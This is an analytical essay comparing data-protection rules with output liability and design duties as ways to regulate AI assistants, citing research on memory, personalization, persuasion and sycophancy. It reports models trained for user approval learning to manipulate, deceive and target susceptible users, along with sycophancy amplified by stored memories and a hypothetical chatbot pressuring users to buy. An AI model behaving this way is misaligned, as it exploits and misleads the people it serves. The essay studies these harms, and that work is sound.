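# Regulating AI assistants through data practices instead of output content

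## What is the difference between regulating an assistant's data and regulating its answers?

An AI assistant is a conversational AI product, such as ChatGPT or Meta AI, that people use for general help or for company. Its provider, the company that offers it to the public, faces two broad kinds of legal constraint. Data rules limit the personal data that the provider may collect, use, share or keep. Output liability makes the provider legally responsible for harm that the assistant's replies cause. Lawmakers who worry that assistants manipulate people, or adapt to individual users in ways that hurt them, can use data rules, output liability or both. Their choice affects which harms the law can address and how early it can do so.

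### The GDPR's limits on data

The best-known data rules are in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It defines personal data as any information that relates to an identifiable person, so a conversation tied to a user's account nearly always counts. The European Commission proposed narrowing that definition in November 2025, but in October 2026 the member states agreed to argue for keeping it in negotiations, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

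Article 5(1) contains the principles that matter most for assistants. Purpose limitation, in point (b), requires a provider to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". It forbids later processing for a new purpose only if that purpose is incompatible with the original ones. The regulation treats public-interest archiving, research and statistics as compatible.

Data minimization, in point (c), restricts the provider to data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purposes. How much data that allows depends largely on how the provider words those purposes. Answering a question about train times takes almost no personal data, whereas a purpose such as long-term personal help could justify keeping a lot of it.

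Point (e), "storage limitation", lets a provider keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. It sets no maximum period, so any fixed limit has to come from another law, a regulator's decision or the provider's own policy. Article 5(2) also requires the provider to be able to demonstrate that it complies with all of this.

### Rules before harm, claims after it

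No single statute creates output liability, so a lawyer in the United States would build a claim mostly from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, an analysis by the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, lists negligence for failure to warn, product liability for defective design, and wrongful death among the claims that may fit. Consumer protection statutes can add liability for deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. Lawyers still dispute how far a provider is protected from these claims by Section 230, the 1996 US statute that shields online services from liability for content that others supply.

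The two approaches usually differ in timing. A data rule binds the provider from the day it starts collecting data, and a regulator can act on a breach even if it harmed nobody. In a tort claim over an answer, the user or the user's family must first show harm and trace it to the assistant. If they succeed, the court orders the provider to pay. Liability still shapes behavior in advance, since a provider that expects to pay will take precautions, but the provider chooses those precautions and a court judges them only after someone has been harmed.

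Whether a rule covers data or answers is a separate question from whether it applies before or after harm. The GDPR lets people claim compensation when misuse of their data has harmed them. A legislature can also restrict answers in advance. Nevada's AB 406 comes close to this by barring providers from offering an AI system specifically programmed to give professional mental health care, even if no one has been harmed. Existing law mostly governs data through advance rules and answers through later claims, but either approach can be used for both.

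### One message, from prompt to advertisement

Suppose a user in Lyon tells an assistant that their back is bad again, they are off work, and they want to cook something tonight for under ten euros. Months ago, they also mentioned having a gluten allergy.

The prompt already contains more than the task needs. The recipe depends on the budget, but not on the back pain or the missed work, which the user volunteered. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), which the outside expert Isabel Barberá wrote for the European Data Protection Board, traces data through a language model service and lists unwitting disclosure of medical or financial details among the risks at the first step. Data minimization cannot stop users from typing more than the task needs, but it can require the provider to limit what it does with the excess, for instance by using filters that flag or anonymize sensitive details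 before the system processes or logs them. The back pain is also health data, for which the GDPR sets stricter conditions. Liability for output cannot arise yet because the assistant has not replied.

Next the application assembles the context window, the text the model uses to generate a reply. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) corrects a common misunderstanding by explaining that chatting with a model almost never changes the model. Instead, the application typically supplies the earlier messages, or a summary of them, again with every turn. It can also add the provider's standing instructions and notes about the user. Apart from the user's own words, the provider's software put everything personal in the context window. A regulator applying minimization can therefore go through the items and ask whether a dinner suggestion requires each one.

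Some of the notes come from memory, the information an assistant stores from earlier conversations and brings into later ones. In Loomba and Leong's example, also a dinner request, the system retrieves an old note about a gluten allergy that the user did not repeat. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 regular users, who had obtained their records under the GDPR and donated them. ChatGPT created 96 percent of the entries unprompted, and the other 4 percent followed an explicit request to store or forget something. About half (52 percent) held psychological information, most often a wish or a goal. By a separate, overlapping measure, 7 percent fell into the GDPR's specially protected categories, mainly health, although OpenAI's documentation described the system as trained not to store sensitive information proactively.

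The same researchers had GPT-4o sort the entries, and its labels matched those of the human annotators 74 percent of the time on average. They classed only 28 percent of the entries as containing personal data, but the legal definition probably covers more, because a note such as "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation" relates to an identifiable account holder even without a name. If so, minimization, purpose limitation and storage limitation apply to practically all the entries. ChatGPT's memory has changed since then. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a newer version that continually updates a broad summary of the user, with the list of separate entries now a legacy option.

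Memory can also contain information that the system inferred about a user and the user never stated. GPT-4o, again acting as judge for Dash and colleagues, rated 77 percent of the entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a similar inference from the message about the bad back could produce "low income" or "depressed". Loomba and Leong point out that California's privacy statute treats inferences that a company uses to profile a consumer as personal information. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate. Loomba and Leong illustrate how memory can become inaccurate with a user who asks for a bakery on behalf of a friend who loves sponge cake, after which the system drops the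 user's own allergy from its notes.

Connected apps give an assistant more personal data to draw on. OpenAI lists content from apps such as Gmail among the sources that ChatGPT may use, along with past chats, custom instructions and files, so an email from a physiotherapist could influence a dinner suggestion. Purpose limitation is harder to satisfy for such an email than for a prompt, because the sender wrote it for another purpose and never dealt with the assistant. Large platforms can also draw on data from their own products. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Meta's revised policy lets it use information from across its products to personalize its AI features.

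Output liability starts with the reply. If the assistant suggests noodles with ordinary soy sauce, which contains wheat, and the user falls ill, the user might argue that the provider negligently failed to warn them, or that a product which holds an allergy note and does not apply it has a defective design. Such a claim depends on the reply and the injury, and the user need not show that the provider broke any data rule. But a provider whose own records listed the allergy would probably struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Data rules matter at this step mainly where the reply itself exposes personal data or gets it wrong.

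The exchange also goes into the chat log, the stored record of the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Providers keep logs to find errors and weak answers. The EDPB report lists risks including unauthorized access, patterns about a person that emerge as logs accumulate, and providers that store everything indefinitely because they have no retention policy. The principle of storage limitation applies directly to these logs. The log is also the obvious evidence for anyone who later sues over a reply.

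Training a model on a user's messages raises a question of purpose limitation, because it is a new use of messages the user wrote for another reason, such as getting dinner. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Data is harder to delete after training, because the provider can search its storage for a saved note, but what a model learns in training is spread across billions of parameters.

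Advertising raises the same question more plainly. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use conversations with its AI to help select the posts and ads people see in most regions. A chat about hiking might bring up ads for hiking boots. Meta excludes conversations about health, religion, politics and some other sensitive topics from ad selection. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the current conversation can determine the ad even for users who switch personalization off, but past chats and memory are used only when it is on. The company did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. It also states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, a law about answers would do little to regulate this use of conversations. A data rule can address it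 directly. Utah's HB 452, for example, forbids suppliers of mental health chatbots from using what a Utah user types to choose or tailor an advertisement.

### Personalization and personality

Berrick and Gray (2025), in *Concepts in AI Governance*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, separate two trends that public debate tends to treat as one. Personalization covers features that adapt to an individual user's preferences, behavior, history or context, as when Meta AI stores the fact that someone is vegan and adjusts its later recipes. Personality covers a system's human-like traits, such as warmth, humor or flattery, and sometimes an invented biography. One of their examples of personality is Anthropic's instruction to its model Claude Opus 4 never to open a reply by praising the question. The instruction applies to every user, and Anthropic needed no information about any of them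 to write it.

Data rules can limit how an assistant adapts to each user, but they don't change the personality it shows to everyone. If an assistant flatters people because of its training and the provider's instructions, it will flatter new users too. It would keep doing so even if a regulator made the provider wipe its memory, disconnect its apps and delete every log after a day. Berrick and Gray list emotional dependency and the encouragement of delusions among the risks of personality, and intimate inferences and exposure of data among the risks of personalization. American law is dividing along similar lines. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that privacy law applies to processing data to personalize a chatbot, while lawsuits and new state statutes focus on harms from human-like behavior.

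The two kinds of regulation sometimes overlap. User data can shape an assistant's personality. In an example from Berrick and Gray, a system adopts an English accent because the user's internet address points to London. Chats that a provider uses for training may also affect the manner of its next model, so purpose limitation can affect that model's personality, although the provider could probably get the same warmth from paid raters. And every assistant adapts to what the user writes. A user who confides a fear has put it into the context window, and no minimization rule will remove it while the user wants an answer about it. Data rules can mainly restrict the material that the provider adds or keeps.

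### Manipulation and harmful personalization

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment instead of informing it. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, warned companies against it in a 2024 blog post that it has since taken down. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot that threatens to end its relationship with a user unless the user buys something from the company that runs the chatbot. The threat exploits the user's attachment, and the company can make it without a profile of the user.

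Harmful personalization is personalization that injures the user, whether or not anyone tries to influence them. Suppose a man tells an assistant in March that his neighbors are spying on him, and the assistant stores this. In April he asks about a noise in the wall, and the assistant brings up the neighbors. The stored note has reinforced a delusion, though nobody intended to steer him. Berrick and Gray argue that users are more likely to hold on to such views, and less likely to question them, when memories carry over between conversations.

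Some cases involve both data and answers. If a companion app's provider used a person's late-night messages about debt to time an offer of online gambling, it would be manipulating them with their own data. A data rule could apply to the use of the messages, and a claim for damages could apply to the resulting loss.

### Design duties

A law can also impose design duties, which govern how a provider builds an assistant or makes it behave. These duties fall outside both data regulation and answer regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, New York's S-3008C forbids companies to offer an AI companion unless they have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during sustained use.

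A design duty governs an assistant's features and behavior, so it can apply to a fixed personality as well as a personalized one. It doesn't limit what data the company may collect or keep, and it doesn't make the company liable for a particular sentence. A company that lacks a required protocol breaks the law even if every reply so far has been harmless. Some design duties do require personal data. For example, a provider that must disable a feature for minors has to find out, or at least estimate, which of its users are minors.

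## Does an assistant that knows less about its user manipulate less?

Supporters of data rules often defend them as safety measures as well as privacy measures. They argue that an assistant or its provider must know about someone's weakness to exploit it, that stored chats, memories and inferred data can reveal it, and that a provider that earns money from personal data has a reason to look for it. They conclude that a law that limits the data will limit the manipulation. The companion app that times a gambling offer to a user's money troubles fits this argument well, because the provider wouldn't know when to send the offer without the saved messages about debt.

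### Duties of loyalty

Some American law professors want to turn this reasoning into a legal duty. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin of Yale Law School compared online companies with doctors and lawyers. Those professionals are fiduciaries, people who must act in a client's interest because the client depends on them and can't easily check their work. A doctor, for example, may not use the embarrassing things a patient tells them to harm the patient. Balkin argued that companies that gather sensitive information and invite users to trust them should owe those users similar duties.

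Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader rule in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would forbid a company to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. This is looser than data minimization in that an assistant could keep a note about a user's gluten allergy for years if it used the note to help them. But it is also stricter, because a companion app that pleads with every user not to log off could breach the duty even if its provider stored nothing about them.

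Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen argued against the fiduciary idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A doctor can earn a living without working against patients, they wrote, but Facebook's advertising income depended on collecting users' data and holding their attention. Its directors also owe duties to shareholders, who gain from that income. A duty to users that always took priority would force the company to abandon its business model, while a weaker duty would prohibit only flagrant abuse. Khan and Pozen worried that legislators would settle for the weaker duty and neglect structural remedies such as antitrust enforcement. Defenders reply that directors' duties to shareholders never entitle a company to break the law, so a statute could put users first. That addresses the objection about corporate law, but a court would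 still have to decide how far an advertising company may profit from what it knows about people.

The objection applies to assistants now that Meta and OpenAI use conversations to select ads. But a provider that sells subscriptions also has a motive to find users' weak spots, because it gains when they feel unable to cancel. It can profit this way without selling any data.

A chatbot can also influence a user without a profile, for example by threatening to end their relationship, and users may reveal a weakness as they type. Harm may therefore come from stored data, from the current conversation, or from how the provider trained and instructed the model. The amount of manipulation that data rules can prevent depends mostly on how much of it comes from stored data.

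### Persuasion with and without a profile

Early studies supported the privacy argument. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported that messages ChatGPT had matched to readers' psychological traits influenced their attitudes and intended behavior in marketing, politics and health. But the readers could not reply to those messages the way people reply to an assistant.

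Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested personalization in live debates. They recruited 900 people in the United States and gave each a side to argue on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to choose persuasive arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

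When GPT-4 had participants' personal data, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than in debates between two people without such data (95 percent confidence interval: 26.0 to 160.7 percent). Without the data, GPT-4 raised those odds by 21.9 percent, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had the same data.

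The relevant comparison for data rules is between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in that result. After the correction, personal data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 percent. The experiment is therefore consistent with the data having no benefit and with it doubling the odds.

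A much larger study found a small effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a given position. The researchers measured opinions on a 100-point scale and compared participants with a control group that had no such conversation.

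The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest was to put the participant's starting opinion, and their written reasons for it, into the model's prompt. The second was to train the models further on conversations labeled with this information and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, another model used all of these data to pick the most promising of several draft replies. Personalization added 0.43 points of persuasion on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point.

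Other changes had larger effects and required no personal data:

- An instruction to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive.
- A second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies added 2.32 points for open models, though only 0.63 on average for commercial ones.
- Two versions of GPT-4o, which differed only in post-training (the further training that follows a model's initial training on text), were 3.50 points apart.

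The two studies' results are closer than they appear from the headline numbers. The 81.2 percent figure compares GPT-4, given personal data, with human opponents, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of the model. To isolate the effect of the data, Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in which GPT-4 used the facts and 150 in which it did not, too few to measure a modest difference precisely. The British sample was about 85 times as large, enough to detect a very small difference.

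Differences in design may explain some of the remaining gap. In the American debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences per round, so its choice of argument mattered a lot. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personal facts helped it choose, since its writing style barely changed. The British conversations averaged seven turns, so a model could try many arguments and learn the participant's views from the replies. Facts supplied in advance would then add less. Neither study tested this explanation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers would learn more by asking which kind of personalization works, and by how much, than by asking whether it works.

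A profile's effect on persuasion depends partly on its accuracy. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic donation appeals with appeals tailored to the reader and appeals tailored to the wrong type of reader. Correctly tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies, while wrongly tailored appeals did worse than generic ones in both. An assistant that has stored many wrong guesses about its user may therefore be less persuasive, and the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate could make a provider's persuasion more effective.

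All these experiments measured persuasion, which is broader than manipulation. Changing someone's mind about biofuel with relevant, true facts respects their judgment. The result closest to manipulation in Hackenburg and colleagues did not require a profile of the user. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, 29.7 percent of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent on average. The researchers found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product of making more claims and didn't themselves persuade people.

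Knowing someone's political affiliation also doesn't reveal much of a weakness to exploit. None of these researchers gave a model a gambler's history and told it to sell that person a bet, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve such a study. The small effect of personalization on political opinion is therefore only weak evidence about the cases that worry privacy advocates most.

### Memory and sycophancy

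Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that a model offers whether or not the user is right. It can make personalization from memory harmful, as when an assistant endorses a user's saved suspicion about the neighbors. It can also harm people without delusions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longitudinal experiment in which sycophantic AI had small but lasting effects even on the median user.

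Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether personal context increases sycophancy. They collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten stories from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the narrator was at fault. The models answered with no background, with a student's full chats, or with a memory profile drawn from those chats.

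| Model | Sycophantic answers, no background | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

This supports limits on memory less than it first appears to, because in three of the models a short profile had a much larger effect than the complete chats, which contained more about the student. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, may have mattered more than the personal facts. Part of the increase did not depend on information about the user, since sycophancy rose by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama when the researchers filled the context with unrelated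 conversations that contained no details about the student.

Knowledge of the user did matter in a separate test, in which two of the models explained political issues. The explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model could correctly infer those views from the chats. On a four-point scale, the match was a quarter to half a point higher when the model inferred a student's politics very accurately than when it inferred nothing.

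*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) used stories from the same forum but gave its nine models no instruction about how to use the personal information, which consisted of invented descriptions with randomly chosen traits. Another model compared answers written with and without a description. The personalized answers were more soothing and more hedged, but they assigned responsibility in much the same way. Together with the results from the students' chats, this suggests that the instruction to personalize causes much of the harm, although invented descriptions may have less effect than real ones.

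Knowing more about users made the models less compliant in some settings. On general advice questions, the answer written with a description of the user accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 27 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The models used the traits described to diagnose the problem differently. In debates, however, the personalized answer was more open to the user's position in 70 percent of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role, saying that an adviser has reason to challenge people, while a conversational peer has reason to get along with them.

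The way a system stores memories also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found more sycophancy than when the models read the earlier chats. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation. On one test in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a memory system raised the sycophancy rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 24.67 percent with the full dialogue to 35.03 percent. A likely reason is that a remark stands out more once the system has turned it into a note. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports that when an agent rewrites a user's claim as guidance for itself, it then applies the claim to subjects the user never meant.

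These findings complicate the case for data minimization. A provider that replaces its transcripts with a brief summary holds less personal data, but the summary may make its assistant more sycophantic than the transcripts would have.

Removing memories altogether does help. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models sets of memories that included a user's beliefs or self-image, then asked questions that called for neutral answers. The median model deferred to the memories on 97 percent of the questions. That figure overstates the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations likely to cause failure and counted a question as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. But switching the memories off substantially reduced the failures, so the memories caused many of them.

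The researchers also tested a filter close to what minimization would require, which passed on only memories closely related to the question. A strict version cut sycophancy from 88 percent to 14 percent, but it withheld so much that the models failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97 percent of the cases that needed them, up from 20 percent. Having a separate model select the memories lost much less of the useful material but left sycophancy almost unchanged.

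### Trials with memory switched on and off

A sycophantic answer doesn't necessarily change the person who reads it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, measured effects on people directly. Participants sought relationship advice from a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and the final analysis included 992 people. The model received summaries of earlier sessions for one group and a profile drawn from a survey for another. For the control group, it started afresh each day.

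Memory made no significant difference to how close people felt to the model, how much they said they had disclosed, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it. Closeness rose with each session in all three groups, so repeated use mattered more than memory did. But in exploratory analyses, people in the memory group accepted slightly more of the model's plausible suggestions (a standardized difference of 0.17, which is conventionally small), and the number of personal details in their messages grew faster from day to day. The researchers did not correct these results for the many comparisons they made, so either could be due to chance.

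On the first day, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the advice than people in the control group. The model in the memory group had no stored information about its users yet, and differed from the control model only in having instructions on how to personalize. So here too, the instructions had an effect in that group that the data could not explain.

The trial can't rule out small effects because the researchers planned it to detect standardized differences of about 0.30. They also instructed every model not to heighten the emotion in a conversation, after seeing that happen in a pilot. A provider that used memory to keep lonely people talking might get quite different results.

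*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to separating the three sources of harm. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers independently varied whether the model could see earlier chats, whether the conversations were about personal matters or public policy, and how much the model behaved like a friend. They controlled its friendliness by adjusting its internal activations. A provider could produce similar behavior through training.

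Access to earlier chats had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. Versions that sought a relationship scored 7.4 points higher for engagement, on a 100-point scale, than versions that avoided one. They also added 6.0 points to the sadness people felt when conversations ended. The subject of conversation had the largest effect on reliance, defined as wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions or acting on what it said. Personal conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for friendliness.

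Akbulut and colleagues, discussing this trial, point out that memory did make people more likely to regard the model as a friend than as a tool. That could affect dependence over a longer period than four weeks.

### How much each source contributes

Some of these results can be expressed as rough shares. The shares in a row may not add up to 100 percent, because they come from separate comparisons and the sources can reinforce one another.

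| Effect measured | Stored data | Present conversation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in political opinion, from Hackenburg and colleagues | about 5% | about 29 to 34% | about 30% |
| Advice that finds no fault, from Jain and colleagues | none detected to about 60%, depending on the model | not separated from training | the remainder, together with the question asked |
| How engaging people find the model, from Kirk and colleagues | none detected | none detected | 7.4 points out of 100; no share known |

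For political opinion, personal data added 0.43 points to the effect of conversations that moved people by 9.4 points on average. Conversing with GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.94 points more than a 200-word written message did. That difference was 29 percent of GPT-4o's total effect, and the share for GPT-4.5 was 34 percent. These shares probably overstate the importance of what users revealed during the conversation, because a conversation also lasts longer and leaves room for more arguments. The estimate for training is the 3.50-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, compared with the newer version's total effect of 11.76 points.

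In tests of sycophantic advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault in 30 percent of cases without a user profile and in roughly 75 percent with one, so the profile accounts for about 60 percent of the no-fault answers given with it. The share is just under half for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 18 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. These shares include the effect of the instruction to personalize, so the data alone must account for less. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant increase from either kind of personal context, but it still found no fault in 41 percent of cases. Providers have since replaced all of these models, and the variation between them is probably a better guide than any single percentage.

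Pulipaka and colleagues gave all the models they tested the same memories, including many that had no bearing on the question. Irrelevant memories distorted the answer in 4 percent of those tests for GPT-5.2 and 91 percent for one version of Qwen3. That variation is evidence about training. A regulator that looked only at what each provider had stored would have seen no difference between the models.

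What users say during a conversation can also influence an assistant more than the data it already had about them. Kelley and Riedl ran ten-round debates between two copies of a model, one of which played the user. A description of the user did not make the other copy abandon its position significantly more often, but rebuttals that drew on the user's supposed personal experience did. The same happened when the simulated user argued for an immediate preference against their own long-term goal. A data rule could hardly prevent this, since the user offers the information to win the argument.

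The claim that revenue from data drives manipulation is harder to test, and none of these experiments tested it. There is evidence that a different incentive can be enough to produce manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users, with no data sales or advertising involved. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else.

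This old result supports one part of the privacy argument, because a model can't single out susceptible users unless it can identify them, and it would have fewer clues with less stored data. But these models had learned in training to target such users, and deleting a user's history would not undo that training. A model could still target a susceptible person who described their situation again in a new conversation.

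## Which personal data may an assistant use, and for what?

It is fairly easy to judge which data most services need for their purpose. A parcel company needs an address but not a birthday. But people ask an assistant about anything, so almost any fact about them could improve some answer. Their income affects which holiday would suit them, and their mood affects how to break bad news. Data minimization would therefore exclude almost nothing if "necessary" meant "possibly helpful".

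The EU's Court of Justice set a stricter test in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), where it considered whether Facebook had to personalize people's feeds to perform its contract with them. It held that the data processing must be objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract. It doubted that personalized content qualified, since Facebook could offer an equivalent service without it. An assistant's provider can argue that its users signed up for personal help, though this argument is stronger for a companion app with a memory than for a tool that answers questions.

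### Three tests of what is necessary

A law can measure necessity against the service as a whole. Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR, for example, lets a company process the data it needs to perform its contract with the user. As with minimization in general, the more broadly the service is described, the more data the company can justify processing.

A stricter test allows the provider to use only the data it needs to carry out the user's express request. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act (2024) comes close to this test. It lets companies collect only data that are reasonably necessary and proportionate for a product or service the consumer requested, and sensitive data, such as health information, only if strictly necessary. A provider might argue that its users requested the entire assistant, which would make the request test the same as the service test. To prevent this, the law has to apply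 the request test to each message separately.

The remaining option is consent, which makes the use of data depend mostly on whether the user agreed rather than on whether the assistant needs it. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, informed, freely given and expressed through a clear affirmative act. Data minimization still applies, but it excludes little once a user has agreed to a purpose as broad as "personalization".

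Providers combine these grounds. Google tells European users in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) that it relies on its contract with them to answer their queries, and on consent for features such as Memory and Voice Match. It cites "legitimate interests" for using location and past conversations to make answers more relevant. This is another GDPR ground, which allows processing without consent if the company needs it for a genuine interest that the user's rights don't outweigh. Google therefore doesn't treat this kind of personalization as required by its contract. It is hard to tell where personalization based on consent begins, though, because Memory also uses past conversations.

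In Europe, a provider that wants to use health data to personalize answers will usually need explicit consent, because neither a contract nor a legitimate interest is enough.

### A dinner recipe under each test

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a quick dinner recipe. Last year she told it that she was recovering from an eating disorder, and it still has that information, along with her approximate location and purchase history. She may have connected a shopping account, but providers can also get purchase data from other sources. OpenAI states in its privacy policy that it could receive purchase information from advertisers, which it uses partly to measure and improve ads.

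| Fact | Necessary for the service? | Necessary for her request? | Allowed by consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Only if the provider promised local help | No, unless she asks about nearby shops or seasonal produce | Yes, if she agreed to its use for this purpose |
| Purchase history | Only if the provider promised help with shopping or meal planning | Only if she asks to use up what she bought, and then only recent groceries | Yes, if she agreed to its use for recipes |
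| Eating disorder | A contract alone is not enough in Europe | No, on a literal reading | Yes, if she explicitly agreed to the use of health data |

The request test gives the clearest answers here. An assistant can write a recipe without any of the three facts, and if it needs to know what she avoids eating, it can ask. Answering takes her a few seconds and leaves her in control of what she reveals. The results of the service and consent tests depend mostly on the provider's marketing and on what she clicked, respectively.

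But the request test goes wrong if she asks for a dinner under 300 calories. The assistant doesn't need her medical history to write that recipe either, so the test excludes the one fact that would give it a reason to hesitate. If the assistant read her request strictly, it would help her starve herself. The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's vital interests, but for health data it applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and she is capable. Consent given while she was well would solve the problem, but during a relapse she might withdraw it because the assistant had started to object.

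She could instead give the assistant a standing instruction during her recovery, such as never to count calories for her. Following it is part of an express request, even months later. The provider can store the instruction without the diagnosis. The instruction still hints at an illness, so European law would probably treat it as health data, but it would reveal less to a thief or an advertising system. The weakness is that she has to think of it in advance and can cancel it.

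A legislature could also let the provider keep the diagnosis but restrict its use. The provider could use the diagnosis to stop its assistant from recommending a crash diet, or to help a diet company find a customer. Purpose limitation can allow the first use and forbid the second, which minimization can't do once the provider has a good reason to store the information.

### What a model can infer without a profile

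Suppose the provider deletes all three facts, but the woman writes that she has been "good" today, has had only coffee, and wants something tiny so that she won't feel disgusting. A capable model can guess the rest from those words, and none of the three tests would exclude them, because she typed them as part of the request.

Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this ability in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) by giving language models comments written by real Reddit users and asking for traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one example, the clue to a commuter's location was a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a driving maneuver associated with Melbourne. Standard anonymization tools offered little protection because they remove names and numbers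 but leave such clues. The researchers scored only traits that human annotators had already worked out with some confidence, so the success rate for randomly chosen people would be lower.

Those models were from 2023, and researchers have since reported similar inferences from photographs. The models that Jain and colleagues tested could sometimes infer students' politics from their chats. Providers now routinely use inference in their products. OpenAI predicts users' ages to keep ads away from minors, using signals such as the times of day when a person uses ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss.

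The ad system also has to detect emotional states. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bar ads from conversations that show grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. A passing mention doesn't necessarily rule out an ad, so the system has to judge how central the problem is. This protection is sensible, but a provider can apply it only by looking for vulnerable people. The same classifier could be used to find them for an advertiser, and only a decision about its use prevents this.

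Data rules apply to an inference that the provider saves to a user's account. An inference that exists only while the model writes a reply is much harder to regulate, because it may leave no readable record. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI promises not to use sensitive personal data to infer characteristics about consumers, but its policies don't explain which data it considers sensitive. It is therefore difficult to tell whether OpenAI's age and vulnerability classifiers break that promise.

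### What a ban on emotional profiling would add

Emotional profiling means classifying someone's mood, personality or weaknesses from their behavior. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan lists it among the open questions that the proposed People-First Chatbot Bill raises. The bill addresses classifying a user's personality or behavioral characteristics without the user's express request.

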